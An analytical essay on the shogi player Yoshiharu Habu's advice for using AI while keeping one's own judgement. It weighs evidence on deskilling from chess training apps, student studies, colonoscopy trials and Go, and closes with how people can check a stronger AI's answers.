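When the moderator raised the singularity, he put the question to Anzai, who called Kurzweil's date of 2045 rather extreme and said people needn't worry about it much, though he wouldn't rule out AI surpassing humans. Anzai also wanted urgent work on ethics and law, because AI systems around the world might one day connect to each other on their own. Sakai was more dismissive in the 2017 magazine conversation, saying that the 2045 claim had no scientific basis and that the singularity would come when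 humans gave up. AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so 2045 no longer looks extreme.

At Keidanren, Habu said nothing about the date or about AI escaping human control. He knew of that risk, since the NHK film a year earlier had covered AI running amok. His argument that a chance above zero is enough reason to think about overworked robots applies just as well to machines that nobody can stop.

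## How does he think people can use AI and keep their own judgement?

Habu was unsure at first. In the summer of 2017 the journalist Arata Kitano interviewed him about Sota Fujii, then a schoolboy, who had won his first 29 games as a professional. Fujii had improved sharply since he began studying with software about a year earlier. According to Foreign Press Center Japan's *Junior High School Prodigy Saves Shogi* (2017), Habu said that nobody yet knew the best way to use the software or what harm it might do, and that it was a mystery how much people would benefit from it.

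Habu was more certain that AI was changing players' taste, their trained sense of which positions look right. In the Keidanren conversation that Anzai and colleagues published, he said that software kept showing players moves they had never considered, which widened the range of play they could accept as beautiful. He expected the information AI selects to change everyone else's taste too. He said that some human and machine tastes would never fit together, but many would merge.

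The generalization from shogi players to everyone else is weak. Players can see whether a strange move wins, so they have a good reason to learn to like it. A video feed shows people whatever keeps them watching, which may just be more of what they already like. Even in shogi, the new variety doesn't last. In the University of Virginia's *Yoshiharu Habu and the A.I. Generation* (2018), a student translation of a Japanese television documentary, the professional player Eiji Iijima says that a new strategy no longer lasts a year. Players use software to find the answer to it.

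Yamanishi asked Habu whether players understood why the new moves were good before they used them. Habu said that fundamentally they probably didn't. They were seeing positions outside their experience, learning from them, and adopting what they could. This is a reasonable way to win games, since people use many things before they know why they work, but a player who copies a move without understanding it doesn't know when it will stop working.

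### Minus 660

In the 2018 documentary, Habu said the programs were strong but players shouldn't treat them as "absolutely correct". He reasoned that each year's program is obsolete a year later, so the current one must have flaws too. At Keidanren, he had said the newest program was supposed to beat the previous year's nine times out of ten.

If next year's program will beat this year's, then this year's program is making mistakes. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't help a player much, because a human may not be able to find those mistakes.

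A player can occasionally be right to disagree with the program. In April 2018 Habu played the first game of a title match against Amahiko Sato, the Meijin. On move 47 he could have defended his king safely, but moved it instead, and the AI's score on the broadcast jumped from minus 660 to plus 580, from clearly behind to clearly ahead. A correct score is already based on the player's best move, so the jump meant that the program had missed Habu's move or underrated it. He won, and the documentary presents this as the first game in which his judgement exceeded the AI's. But the same program might have found the move with a few more minutes to search, and one game is little evidence of how often Habu would be right to disagree.

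### Set down at 1,000 metres

By April 2026 Habu had a clearer idea of the harm. He describes it in *AI and the Unknown*, which Chiemi Tsukada reported and wrote, so some of the wording may be hers. Before AI, he says, players built each thought on what they had already worked out, like someone climbing a mountain one step at a time. Players who leave that process to AI get into trouble when the opponent plays something they haven't prepared for. Habu says it feels as if a helicopter has suddenly set them down at about 1,000 metres and they have been told to climb from there. Without AI as their compass, they no longer know where they are or which way to go, and even experienced professionals make more mistakes at that moment.

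The 2018 documentary has an example. Masayuki Toyoshima had failed in all four of his earlier attempts at a major title. He had stopped attending study groups with other players and played more than a thousand practice games against software before he challenged Habu for the Kisei title. After 42 moves of the first game, Toyoshima had used 11 minutes and Habu 53, and Toyoshima went on to win. In the fourth game he was again playing quickly from his research when Habu made a risky pawn move. Toyoshima had studied the position many times but hadn't thought Habu would play it. He spent 32 minutes on his reply and 49 on another move soon afterwards. Later, short of time, he dropped a knight on the wrong one of two squares and lost.

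Toyoshima used the software less before the deciding game. He won that game and the title after playing a passive-looking rook move that Habu hadn't considered and that didn't feel to Habu like a computer's idea. This fits Habu's account, but preparing with software had also helped Toyoshima reach the deciding game. Players ran short of time after surprises long before they had computers, and Habu gives no figures showing that they now handle surprises worse.

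He thinks players should make the reasons for a move, and the steps leading up to it, their own. That goes further than what he described in 2017, when players took what they could use without understanding it. He doesn't explain how to do this with a program that gives no reasons, but one way is to experiment. If the software recommends a knight move, the player can try the move they would have preferred and see how the program beats it, then shift one pawn and check whether the knight move is still best. A dozen such experiments take much longer than memorising the move, but they teach the player a good deal about what it depends on.

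Habu also recommends sometimes deliberately working without AI, by facing unfamiliar positions alone and by arguing with other people until the group reaches a conclusion, even if they make mistakes along the way. He says he is still experimenting himself, and that age and experience don't matter because everyone is at the same starting line. This is modest but hard to believe, because he spent three decades learning shogi before strong AI arrived and already has much of the knowledge he is telling younger people to acquire.

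He denies that AI in itself weakens thinking. He says people who bring their own questions to it might well learn in half a year what would otherwise take five years.

### A button that shows the best move

A chess experiment comes closest to testing this. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani built a training app that chess-club members used for twelve weeks. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that 216 people took part. All of them had trained for a year or more, and roughly half were 18 or younger. Poulidis explains in *AI-Enabled Chess Training* that the app alerted every player when a position contained an important opportunity, then showed them after their move whether they had found it. The researchers also gave some players, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move at any time. Players without the button improved by 64%,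 and players with it by 30%.

They used the button sparingly at first. By the end, Knowledge at Wharton reports, they were pressing it every three or four moves, although they told interviewers they knew it was bad for their learning. Strong players overused it too. Those who played because they enjoyed chess held back somewhat better, but not enough. The gap remained when the researchers tested everyone again weeks later.

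This is good evidence for Habu's remedy, because the alert showed players where to think without doing the thinking for them. But these players knew the right advice and didn't follow it, which counts against his confidence in the individual. The experiment doesn't show whether training with AI works better than training without it, because everyone trained with AI. Players with the button also completed fewer games, which may explain part of the gap.

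A trial at a Turkish high school found a similar pattern. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) let pupils practise with GPT-4 and then took it away. The trial covered nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost. Pupils who had used the plain chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had it. A tutoring version with safeguards avoided most of the harm.

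The largest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 Chinese pupils for 30 months and compared how their results changed as they took up AI at different times. Homework scores rose by 18%, and pupils finished their homework 30% faster. But within six months, their scores in monthly exams taken without AI had fallen by 20%. Scores in the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24% respectively, and that loss took about two years to appear in full, so an experiment lasting a few weeks would have missed most of it.

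The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports that pupils who used AI did just as well in exams as classmates who didn't, provided they spent as long on their homework. They hadn't been better pupils to begin with. This is close to Habu's view that the damage comes from handing over the thinking rather than from AI itself. The study doesn't prove it, because the pupils chose whether and how to use AI and reported for themselves when they had started. A pupil who was losing interest in school might have taken up AI for that reason and done worse in exams anyway.

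AI may also make people quicker to give up. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading questions, about half of them with AI at first. On the last three questions, when nobody had AI, those who had used it got 76% right, compared with 89% for the others. The people who had used AI also skipped more questions. If that carries over to harder work, people who get partway with AI, as in Habu's helicopter comparison, may give up when they have to continue without it.

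None of these studies supports a tenfold speed-up. Fujii's rise after he took up software is the best evidence for one, but he was already an exceptional player.

### Doctors and Go players

Habu's professionals already have their skills, so doctors are a closer comparison than the pupils, who were failing to gain one. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examine the bowel with a camera, and whose clinics had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The study compared 1,443 examinations, but it wasn't randomised, and the patients may have differed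 between the two periods.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they had AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a change too small to mean anything. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The final rate wasn't reliably different from their starting rate.

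Both results can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. But the less experienced doctors in their study had well over a year of extra practice by the end, which could hide a small loss, and some of them did fewer than thirty examinations in the last phase. The two studies don't clearly show that doctors lost skill, but the groups were too small to be sure either way.

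The evidence from Go is more encouraging. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The players made significantly better decisions and tried more new moves after AlphaGo, the program that defeated Lee Sedol in 2016. Jang (2026) reports in *AI Advances after AlphaGo* that Lee now says Go has shown that people improve faster the more they understand and learn from AI.

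In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that professional Go players improved most in the early part of the game, which is the easiest to prepare at home. Some of the gain may therefore come from remembering the AI's moves rather than from better judgement. But the professionals as a group did get better at playing unaided, which supports Habu's refusal to say that AI weakens thinking.

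### Better marks for less work

Habu addresses his advice to individuals, and a professional player has good reason to follow it. Players can't consult software during a game, so one who has skipped the steps soon plays worse. A Chinese pupil who skips them gets a better homework mark and a free evening, and the harm may not show until two years later. Each teacher sees the pupil in only one subject, where a drop in one exam looks ordinary. Employers have even less reason to notice, because most never ask anyone to work without the tools. If a manager counts finished reports, an employee who stops to understand each one looks slow.

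Telling people to be more disciplined won't change that, as the chess players showed, but institutions can change the rules. *Developing Business Thinking through AI Use and Dialogue* (Matsui, 2026), from the same magazine issue as Habu's essay, describes how the business school Globis forbids students to have AI write their assignments but encourages them to practise thinking with it. Strömberg and colleagues want schools to give more weight to in-person exams. Hamsa Bastani suggests building delays into the software, so that learners wait perhaps 30 seconds for a hint. Employers could similarly have trainees attempt some tasks unaided and give them time to do so, but a firm pays for this now and may later lose the trainee to a competitor.

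### Checking a stronger machine

Habu's helicopter comparison holds only when people eventually have to continue without AI, as players do in an official game. A doctor or an accountant can usually keep using AI all day. They need their own judgement more for noticing the AI's mistakes than for working without it, and those mistakes get harder to notice as the AI improves.

Suppose a program reads 100 scans and gets 95 right. A doctor overrules it ten times, correcting four of its five mistakes but also changing six correct answers to wrong ones, so the patients would have been better off without the check. If all mistakes are equally bad, overruling the program helps only when the doctor is right more than half the times they do it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found the same problem in practice. Where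 the AI alone did better than the people alone, combining them tended to produce worse results than using the AI alone.

A check can still be worthwhile if one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. A doctor who orders a second scan whenever something looks odd will order some unnecessary scans, but may save a life. People can also check some answers that they could never have found themselves. A professional player who would have missed a long checkmate can follow it move by move and see that it works. Habu's advice to learn the reasons is most useful here, because that is how people learn what to look for.

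When nobody can follow an AI's reasons, as with the moves Habu thought a human wouldn't find in a hundred years, a person can do little to check its answer. They can still check whether it was given the right question. A doctor who has talked to a patient will know that the patient would rather have six good months than a longer time in hospital, which the AI may not have been told.
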